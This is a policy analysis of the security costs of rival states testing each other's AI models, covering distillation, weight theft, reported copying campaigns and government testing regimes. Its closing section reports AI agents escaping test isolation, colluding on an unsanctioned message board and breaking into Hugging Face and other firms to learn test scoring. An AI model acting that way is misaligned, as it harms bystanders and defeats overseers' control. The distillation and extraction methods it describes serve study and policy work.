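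A student may also acquire traits that nobody intended to copy. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) gave teachers a hidden preference, such as one for a certain animal, and removed every mention of it from the students' training data. The students still picked up the preference from ordinary solutions to mathematics problems. A state that trains on a rival's transcripts therefore also takes some risk, because it cannot tell by reading them what else its model will learn.

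There is little evidence yet on the newest frontier models. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) trained a student model on 5,000 examples of programming work by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, taken from transcripts already posted online. The student scored 64.6% on one programming test and 52.4% on another, compared with 47.0% and 24.6% for a student of Qwen3.8-Max, a weaker teacher. But Wang reports no scores from before the training, ran each version once, and is promoting a service that sells such data. The Fable 5 student's score on the first test also fell from 66% to 34% partway through training before recovering, so the final scores could easily have been different.

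None of these experiments covers the skills that a red-line test measures. The transcript of a cyber test is a set of worked examples of breaking into networks, so if a student model can learn from it, it learns the ability that the agreement forbids. The mixed results in programming raise some doubt about how well this would work, but they come from small student models and short exercises.

### Why answers are too small to hold the weights

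The amount of output a tester receives limits how much of a model they could copy exactly. Suppose a model has one trillion weights, each stored in one byte. The weights then take up one terabyte, or a million megabytes. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000) bits of information, or about 2.1 bytes. Ten million output tokens therefore carry at most 21 megabytes, and the weights are about 48,000 times larger. If the developer stores each weight in half a byte, as some do, the weights are still about 24,000 times larger.

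This upper limit is generous because it assumes that all tokens are equally likely and that the answers contain only the weights, which could happen only if an insider had tampered with the system. Real answers address the question and reveal very little about any particular weight.

Ten million tokens is a modest test, however. AISI allows up to 50 million for a single attempt at a task. A campaign of 1,000 such attempts could use 50 billion tokens, although the model would read many of these rather than write them. If it wrote them all, they could carry about 100 gigabytes, or a tenth of the weights.

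The limit also applies only to answers. If the tester sees the full output probabilities, each token provides as many independent numbers as the model's width. At a width of 10,000 and two bytes per number, that is 20 kilobytes per token, or 200 gigabytes for ten million tokens. With that access, the model's size alone offers little protection, and the host relies on nobody knowing how to work backwards past the last layer. In a model of this size, that layer would hold one billion of the trillion weights, or 0.1%.

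This limit does not apply to distillation, because distillation does not reproduce the teacher's weights. The student model already has weights that encode most of what it needs, and training adjusts them until its behavior resembles the teacher's. Many different sets of weights can produce similar behavior. Muennighoff and colleagues used 1,000 worked solutions, which would fit in ten million tokens at 10,000 tokens each. A transcript of that size can teach another model some of what the teacher can do, even if it is tens of thousands of times too small to copy the teacher's weights.

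### More ways in for a thief

A thief who breaks into the machine that holds the weights can copy them directly, without having to infer them from the model's answers. Copying a terabyte over an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours. The main danger to the weights is therefore that a test creates new ways to reach that machine.

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues studied this danger in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for RAND, an American research organization. According to Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote it, the report identifies 38 ways to steal weights and estimates which attackers could use each one, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. It also defines five levels of security.

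A foreign test adds accounts, network connections, equipment and people, each of which gives an attacker another possible way in. If each entry point had an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of at least one failure would be about 10% with ten entry points and about 18% with twenty. These percentages are invented, and real entry points are not equally weak, but adding more can only increase the total risk.

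The host can keep the added risk to the weights fairly low by holding them in one guarded place while the tester sends questions from outside. It could also restrict the connection to carry little more than the answers. At 21 megabytes per test, a thief who controlled that connection would need about 48,000 tests to get the weights out.

Protecting the developer's methods is harder. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends the RAND work from weights to the techniques and know-how behind them, and lists 44 ways to steal these. Know-how is held in code, documents and people's memories, and it can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The experts consulted for the report rated human routes, such as recruiting or befriending staff, as highly feasible for every class of attacker. An on-site inspection puts foreign specialists in the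 same building as the staff who know the most about these methods.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. On that trend, a rival that learned two years' worth of unpublished methods could reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing power. Someone who steals a model's weights may also learn some of these methods, because the weights carry traces of how the developer produced them.

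The main advice in the RAND reports is to divide up information so that fewer people know all of it and fewer devices hold any of it. The two highest levels of protection require isolated facilities, government-style vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. A developer probably could not host a rival's inspectors under such rules unless it kept them in a separate building with only a terminal. The reports rest on expert judgment and do not measure how often thefts occur, so a host can use them to compare arrangements but not to estimate how much risk each one carries.

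### From the laboratory to a state-run test

The researchers in these studies wanted to show that their attacks worked and publish the results. Carlini and colleagues stopped before the most valuable step, and most of the known costs are below $10,000. A state could spend thousands of times as much and would keep any better method secret, so published attacks show the least that a capable tester could extract. The researchers also had only the access of an ordinary customer. A treaty tester might have the safeguards switched off, the reasoning visible and the output probabilities restored, and no published experiment has measured how much a student model learns under all three conditions together.

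In other ways a state tester is worse placed than a customer. The host knows who is asking and can stop a test that starts to look like data collection. It can also limit the number of tokens, although a tight limit would weaken the test, because the tester needs many attempts to draw out what the model can do. The host would often struggle to tell a good test from a good distillation run, since both consist of hard, varied questions with long worked answers.

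It is also unclear how the results apply to strong students. The chemistry experiment suggests that a stronger student learns more from the same examples, while the experiment with GPT-5.4 mini suggests that a copier with good models of its own gains little. The students in these experiments had at most 32 billion weights. Nobody has published a trial in which one frontier model learns from the transcripts of a slightly better one, which is the case that matters most between the United States and China.

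The experiments measure what a copier can extract from a model, but not how much more a rival could extract under a treaty. A rival can already buy access to many frontier models like any other customer, and companies have accused competitors of copying their models this way. How much a test adds therefore depends on how much copying already happens without one.

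## Field reports: copying through ordinary access and testing of open-weight models

The fullest public account of copying through ordinary access is *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic accused three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and using the answers to improve their own models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough for an account to pass as a busy customer.

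Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It says the companies got around this by buying access from resellers, who spread the traffic over large networks of accounts and replaced each account Anthropic banned. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers.

### The American accusations

MiniMax had more than 13 million of the exchanges, mostly about programming and using software tools. Moonshot had more than 3.4 million, on similar skills plus data analysis and computer vision, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek had only about 150,000, or roughly 1% of the total, but some of its requests were unusually useful for training. It asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. It also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. A developer can use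 such grades as the reward when training a model by trial and error.

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's activity with its product plans. Outsiders cannot verify any of this without the records. Even if every attribution is right, Anthropic could see what the companies asked but not how much their models improved as a result.

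Anthropic also had an interest beyond protecting its product. It supports American export controls on advanced chips, and it argued in the same post that the campaigns strengthen the case for them because copying on this scale also requires those chips.

OpenAI made a similar charge on February 12, in a memo to the US House of Representatives' committee on competition with China. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times (2026). According to Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models automatically and had used third-party routers to get around its access restrictions. OpenAI competes with DeepSeek and was writing to lawmakers who could act against it.

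DeepSeek has given a partial answer about an earlier model, V3. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company as acknowledging that some web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek denied deliberately including OpenAI's outputs in the last phase of pre-training. The denial does not cover the stages after pre-training, when developers often train a model on another model's worked answers.

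Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make its Gemini model reveal its full reasoning. Google says it detected the campaign as it happened and protected the reasoning. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes those behind such attempts only as private companies and researchers around the world. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, lists Google among the companies that had reported distillation by Chinese firms, but Google's account of this campaign names no Chinese company.

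In an April 23 memo to federal agencies, the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, also accused foreign actors, mostly based in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The memo named no companies (Defense One, 2026). A day earlier, a House committee had advanced a bill that would create a public list of the companies responsible and allow sanctions against them.

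Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) argues for sanctions but concedes that the public record does not show how much any Chinese developer depends on distillation. It also acknowledges that the debate has so far relied on disclosures by the companies targeted for distillation.

Toner, who leads a security research center at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, reached a similar view. She considers the evidence of copying strong but thinks it unlikely that copying is the main reason Chinese companies keep up. She told the senators that copying lets a developer shorten or skip some steps in building a model, but not all of them.

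### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026. According to Quartz (2026), the company said that K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, outperformed every rival except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Moonshot promised to publish the weights on July 27.

On July 22 Kratsios wrote on X that the US government had information that Moonshot "distilled Anthropic’s Fable for the development of its K3 model", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic’s leading frontier* (2026). He also alleged that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. The February report makes the copying charge more plausible because it describes Moonshot doing the same thing before, but it covers earlier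 traffic and so isn't evidence of how Moonshot built K3.

The same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese companies that engage in covert, large-scale distillation and add them to the Entity List. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), listing a company would effectively cut off unlicensed American access to it.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied on July 27. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), its spokesperson said that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis. The spokesperson also called them a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and pointed out that nearly 200 American startups had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models. These startups have an interest in keeping that access, since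 they build products on the models.

The ministry also complained that Washington had ignored how soon Chinese models follow American ones. Its unstated argument was presumably that copying would take longer. Anthropic's account of MiniMax's campaign weakens this argument. When Anthropic released a new model partway through, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. But collecting answers quickly doesn't mean a company can quickly train a 2.8-trillion-weight model on them, and a short gap does suggest that Moonshot had built most of K3 by other means.

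Others doubted that copying explained much of K3's success. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that much of it came from the talent, infrastructure and resources that went into the model. Nvidia's chief executive, whose company sells chips that developers in both countries want, said the answer was to embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it.

The dispute has made mutual testing harder to propose, whatever Moonshot did. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes accusations on both sides. A Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in Claude, and the Chinese company Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. Xiao, deputy director of a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that such exchanges could undermine the AI dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to start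 in May. An American official who offered Chinese testers deeper access to Claude would now have to explain why the government was sharing what it had just accused China of stealing.

### How a test compares with a campaign

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Department of Commerce, publishes enough about its methods to allow a rough comparison of volumes. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model from another Chinese company. One part of it, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks in which the model must turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's software into a working attack. CAISI allowed the model up to 300 messages per task, so one run through the set produces at most

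41 × 300 = 12,300 messages.

If each message counts as one exchange, the three campaigns that Anthropic reported were together about 1,300 times as large.

A full evaluation contains much more than this. CAISI also used 285 hacking challenges, 489 programming problems and 143 mathematics problems. It limited the hacking and programming tasks by tokens, not messages. But if they too took 300 messages each, and the mathematics problems took one each, the total would be

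(41 + 285 + 489) × 300 + 143 ≈ 245,000 messages.

| Reported campaign | Exchanges | Compared with the exploit test (12,300) | Compared with the wider test (245,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against Gemini, culprit unnamed | 100,000 | 8 times | 0.4 times |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12 times | 0.6 times |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 280 times | 14 times |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 1,060 times | 53 times |
| All three against Claude | 16 million | 1,300 times | 65 times |

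The ratio therefore depends heavily on which test is compared with which campaign. A host could reasonably point out that the wider test would collect more answers than DeepSeek's whole reported campaign, even without counting repeat runs and several other parts of the evaluation.

Messages also differ in how useful they are for training, which a count doesn't measure. The 12,300 messages of the exploit test form 41 long transcripts about one piece of software, so a student model would learn less from them than from 12,300 separate examples. But Muennighoff and colleagues' student model improved greatly with only 1,000 well-chosen examples. A small test can give a rival a useful training set if it covers the skills the rival lacks.

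Tokens may be a fairer measure for long tasks. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AISI gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated network, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, or a billion in total. Anthropic does not say how long the exchanges with Claude were, but if they averaged 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would total 16 billion tokens, only 16 times as many. The real difference is probably larger, because much of the billion would be text that the model read rather than wrote.

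What leaks also depends on who chooses the questions. A copier asks about whatever its own model does badly, while a treaty tester should ask only about the red lines. For example, a tester checking for dangerous abilities would probably not need the model to grade thousands of answers, but such grading was one of the more valuable things DeepSeek allegedly got from Claude.

### Testing a rival's model without asking

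CAISI did not need Z.ai's permission to test GLM-5.2. It downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using a version hosted by Z.ai or another company. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that it had set the model up correctly. CAISI could use private tests because Z.ai never saw the questions.

CAISI has tested Chinese models since 2025. It first compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

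The table below gives one result from each of four later evaluations, including the joint one with AISI.

| Chinese model | Test | Chinese model's result | American result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Hacking challenges (Cybench) | 40% | 73.5% (GPT-5) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Moving software to another programming language (PortBench) | 44% | 78% (GPT-5.5) |
| GLM-5.2 | Stages of building an attack (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 57.2% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
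| Kimi K3 | Attacks that ran code of the model's choosing (ExploitBench) | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 (average of the leading models) |

To combine many tests into one score, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates both from the full set of results, assuming that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) rescaled model abilities so that every 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 would solve a task about 93% of the time if DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve it half the time.

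CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro was within six points of GPT-5.5 on graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and every mathematics test, but far behind on PortBench, which CAISI built and has not released. A private test is harder to train for, and CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results. These are good reasons to prefer CAISI's estimate, though DeepSeek cannot check PortBench without access to it.

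The tester was not neutral, either. President Trump's AI Action Plan had instructed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick responded to the first results by declaring that "American AI dominates". China's Ministry of Commerce had answered the distillation charges by complaining that Washington was politicizing technology, and a Chinese developer could fairly say the same of a test whose results a cabinet member announced in this way. Xiao also lists American plans for extra security reviews of Chinese models among the signs of growing distrust.

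Some findings are less favorable to the United States. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Kimi K3 did well enough on The Last Ones, a simulated network, to worry the British and American governments. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 finished the network in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

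### What publishing the weights has already cost

Because Moonshot has published K3's weights, it would give up almost nothing under a treaty that let American inspectors test the model. Anthropic or OpenAI would give up a good deal more under the same treaty, because they keep the weights of their best models secret. China cannot test those models the way CAISI tests Chinese ones. CAISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, unlike the versions available to the public.

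A company that releases a model's weights can still keep some things secret. NVIDIA's page on K3 lists the size and collection of its training data as undisclosed, so a rival with the model does not necessarily know how to build the next one. The rival also can't learn anything certain from a published model about a better one that the same company is keeping for its own use, and that unreleased model may matter most for a red line on what models can do.

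Testing after publication is also too late to prevent a violation. If CAISI had found after the weights were released that K3 could design a biological weapon, anyone with a copy could have used it for that purpose, and Moonshot could not have recalled it. Open weights remove most of the security risk of inspection, but they also give everyone any dangerous ability the model has. The two agencies published their K3 results on July 23, a few days before the weights were released. But because of how K3 was hosted, they could run only some of their tests, which made their estimate of its hacking ability less certain.

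China's advantage here may also be temporary. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the model, so it can make business sense for a developer short of chips. A developer with enough chips might prefer to keep its best model's weights private, and China would then face the same dilemma about inspection as the United States.

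### What a formal test would add

For a closed model that is already on sale, a test limited to ordinary answers would probably do the owner little further harm. If Anthropic is right, Chinese companies obtained 16 million exchanges with Claude without any agreement, so another 12,300 from a tester whose identity and questions Anthropic knew would make little difference. But the test would also provide little assurance, because a rival's government could already run it by buying access through the same resellers.

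A treaty is therefore useful mainly for the access that customers do not get, and that access is also the source of the new losses. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at cyberattacks. If Moonshot learned from Fable through ordinary accounts, Fable's safeguards may have withheld the examples that would have taught K3 to attack. This is speculative, since K3 could be weak at hacking for many other reasons. But if it is right, a tester working with the safeguards off would collect those examples.

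Toner argues that test results overlap very little with trade secrets. She was recommending that American companies report results to their own government, and suggested that findings on weapons and hacking go directly to the government instead of to the public. Her argument supports giving a rival a short verdict more than giving it the transcripts.

Testing before release would also shorten the owner's lead. MiniMax switched to Anthropic's new model within a day, which suggests that copiers highly value having the latest one. If the American lead is about eight months, as CAISI estimated in the spring, a rival that saw a model two months before its release would see it earlier by a quarter of that lead. The rival could not turn all of that time into progress, but it would also learn what its own developers should aim for next.

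## Current practice: how governments and competing companies test models

Governments already test closed models before release, often with the safeguards switched off, and the leading American companies have repeatedly agreed to this. In nearly every case, the tester works for the company's own government or a close ally.

### The American agreements

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements to give the US government's AI Safety Institute access to their major new models before and after release. The Trump administration later renamed the institute CAISI. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the administration's priorities. On May 5, 2026, it signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*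 (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put speed first to beat China.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* sets out the main terms. Developers frequently provide CAISI with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements support testing in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST did not announce how long a test lasts, or whether testers fine-tune a model, read its internal activations or hold its weights.

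A good test of whether a model can help with nuclear or biological weapons may contain questions that are dangerous to reveal. In classified testing, an American agency can ask an American company's model these questions in a secure room, where everyone present must by law keep the questions and answers secret. Such secrecy would be very hard to achieve between rivals like the United States and China, because no body of secrecy law covers officials from both countries.

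NIST also says that the agreements help the government understand "the state of international AI competition". An American company has little to fear from this because the tester is its own government, but a Chinese company that accepted the same tester would be helping the United States measure its lead over China.

### Thirty days

A White House executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a second route. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, decides which models qualify based on classified tests of hacking ability. A model dangerous only in biology would apparently not qualify.

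The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", so the public may have to wait longer. In return, the order makes access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. A host state would want roughly the same protections from a foreign tester.

The administration completed the framework in early August and kept it private. According to The Next Web, the tests and the threshold are classified but the framework itself is not. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) described some of its terms, citing people briefed on it. The models are kept in high-security environments, where only certain employees can use them and their use is logged in detail. Officials from several agencies take part in the review. The framework excludes open models and does not make clear whether any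 foreign government could count as a trusted partner.

Thirty days is a reasonable time to run tests, but a tester has to arrive with them already written. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours for AISI's hardest network, so a tester could fit 46 runs into 30 days (720 hours), even one after another. But AISI needed five months to build that network, so a tester will have little time to develop new tests if the model does something unexpected.

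Axios also reported that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the released version. This makes the results more relevant to the public, because two checkpoints of the same model can score very differently. Testing near release is less suitable for checking the Beijing red lines, which a model could cross during training or while only the developer's staff were using it.

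The order rules out mandatory licensing, but companies have had good reason to cooperate. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied on June 26, and the administration had approved a broad launch by July 8.

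The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. The center is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but the sequence of events supports its argument. OpenAI had just seen its closest competitor lose two products, so it could hardly have treated the request as optional. A foreign government testing an American model would have no comparable leverage over its developer.

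The American results may also stay secret. In June, Gizmodo cited a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the administration implemented the order. CAISI still published its findings on Kimi K3 in July, so the pause was evidently only partial. The US government knows the results because it ran the tests, but a treaty partner would need to be told at least the verdict and given some reason to believe it.

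None of these testing arrangements is meant for a rival's models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) notes that the framework depends on voluntary cooperation and was not built for companies from adversarial nations.

### What an ally gets

Britain's AISI has no legal power to make companies submit models, and they have done so voluntarily. In April 2024 the British and American governments agreed to work together on testing. Late that year their institutes jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. On a set of 40 public hacking challenges, o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. The institutes cautioned that they had limited time for the tests.

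The institutes have since gained deeper access. In 2025 OpenAI described how both had tested ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. CAISI found two flaws that, combined with another attack, let an outsider take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day. AISI examined the safeguards against biological misuse and reported more than a dozen weaknesses. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of the safeguards, model versions with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of its misuse monitor for this work.

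A hostile tester would want the same access. AISI reported the weaknesses it found because it wanted them fixed. A rival could report ten weaknesses and keep the two most useful for itself, and OpenAI would have no way of knowing.

Access for a safety institute may also mean access for intelligence agencies. In April 2026, when Anthropic was limiting Mythos Preview to around 40 organizations, the NSA was using it, according to Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. The NSA's British counterparts said they had access through AISI. The two countries' agencies have shared intelligence since the 1940s, so British access probably worried few people in Washington. But a state that accepted safety testers from a rival would have to assume that the rival's intelligence agencies would see whatever the testers saw.

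*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays a Politico report of September 24 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models even from an ally's testing body, the UK AI Security Institute, until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models, and gave as the reason "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model.

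The administration soon changed its mind. On October 11, the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The companies and the White House did not immediately comment. Two days later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown whether the unpublished framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

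A model that can find unknown flaws in software gives an advantage to whoever has it first, and the United States wanted time to fix its own systems before anyone else could look for flaws in them. The official's explanation did not depend on distrust of Britain, and it applies much more strongly to China. A treaty that promised a rival access before release would therefore have to specify how long the host may keep a model to itself first, and each extra week would make the test less likely to finish before the launch.

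### Access by legal power

The European Union relies less on companies' goodwill because Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models. The Commission can do this when the documents a company has supplied are not enough to show that it is complying with the Act, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can request access through an API, the interface that lets software send questions to a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

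A request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

These powers took effect on August 2, 2026. The Commission had already negotiated access to Anthropic's Mythos. It confirmed an agreement with the company around June 1, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

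The power also has a gap that matters for red lines. It applies to models that a company places on the EU market, so a company can generally avoid it by not offering a model there, and developers often hold back the models that most worry governments. The gap would be wider for a rival state. Beijing cannot threaten to shut Claude out of the Chinese market, because Anthropic does not sell it there.

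Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require a company that offers a generative AI service able to influence public opinion to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. The accompanying technical standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Assessors put at least 1,000 of these questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

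These checks would do little to verify a red line. They need only ordinary access and examine a model's answers in its normal state, but a determined attacker would first try to remove the model's safeguards. The pass mark is also too lenient, because a service can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, while a single working design for a biological weapon would violate the Beijing statement.

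Chinese researchers also study dangerous abilities in AI models. In 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published tests covering cyberattacks, biological risks and self-replication. These tests were for research, and models did not have to pass them before release.

### Joint exercises between governments

In November 2024 nine countries and the European Commission launched an international network of AI institutes. Its members included the United States, Britain, France, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, but not China. The network began with trial runs of joint testing. The first used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to see whether institutes running the same test would get the same result. The second used Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 to compare tests in ten languages. A third, in 2025, tested AI agents in areas including leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

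The first two exercises used only open-weight models, so no government had to ask a company for anything secret. This made the exercises easy to organize, but they could not show whether ten governments could safely share a closed model.

They did address a difficulty that rivals would also face. If an American and a Chinese team got different results from testing the same model, each might suspect the other of cheating when the cause was a small difference in set-up, such as the wording of a prompt. Rivals could practice on an open-weight model with almost no risk to their security, and they would probably be wise to do so before anyone asked to test a closed one.

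### Competitors testing each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. AiNews reports that each gave the other API access to versions with fewer safeguards. Each company used its own tests. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

On questions designed to provoke invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far less often but made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with harmful requests, but that o3 behaved as well as or better than the Claude models on many of the tests.

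This is the closest existing example of rivals testing each other, and it shows that competition alone does not prevent testing. But the companies risked very little. All the models were already on sale, so neither company saw an unreleased product or handed over weights. The tests mostly concerned how the models behave, such as whether they flatter users or go along with misuse, and publishing a competitor's score for flattery does not give anyone a weapon.

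According to SQ Magazine, Anthropic had restricted OpenAI's use of Claude for violating its terms of service at about the time of the joint tests, but the tests went ahead. Anthropic could penalize OpenAI because OpenAI is a known customer, but it had no similar leverage over the resellers behind the alleged distillation campaigns.

### Which protections would survive between hostile states

The American arrangements rely mainly on contracts, which define what a tester may do with a model and allow a company to sue if the tester breaks them. Between hostile states, no court could force either side to pay damages or return what it had taken, so the injured state would have to punish the other itself, for example by ending the tests or imposing sanctions. A written agreement would still be useful because it would settle in advance what counts as a violation.

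Security clearances would give even less protection. An American official who leaks a company's secrets can lose their job or go to prison, whereas a Chinese official who brought home the methods behind Claude might well be promoted. Vetting selects people who are loyal to the state that employs them, so a rival's vetting of its own inspectors would make the problem worse.

A leak to an ally does less harm than a leak to a rival, because an ally is less likely to use the secret against its source. Britain's experience in September suggests that even an alliance does not guarantee access when a model has an immediate military use.

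Physical controls would be much more reliable. Secure storage, access logs and a short list of approved users do not depend on the tester's good intentions, as long as the host runs the machines. The American framework reportedly already applies all three to officials, whom the companies have far less reason to fear than a rival state's testers.

Rival states would probably still share some interest in testing. Developers accept government testing partly because they learn from it. OpenAI, for example, learned of two serious flaws this way. The United States and China both have reason to fear a model that could help a terrorist group build a biological weapon, and neither gains much from the sale of such a model. Their interests diverge on hacking, because each would like its own models to be very good at it. Testing for biological risks may therefore be an easier place to start than testing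 for cyberattacks, although the biology questions are more dangerous to share.

Either side could also stop the testing. If a tester misbehaves, the host can cut off its access, including to later models. Coe and Vaynman's theory relies on this kind of threat, which works well against a tester that expects to learn a little from every new model for years, but badly against one that can take everything it wants in a single visit.

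### When the model attacks from inside the test

Besides the risk of theft by the tester, testing can endanger testers and bystanders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.

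Other companies then reported their own cases. Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* describes Anthropic's disclosure that its models had accessed three companies' systems during tests. In August, Nolan (2026) reported that Meta had become the third major developer to disclose such a breach. Google confirmed one in September.

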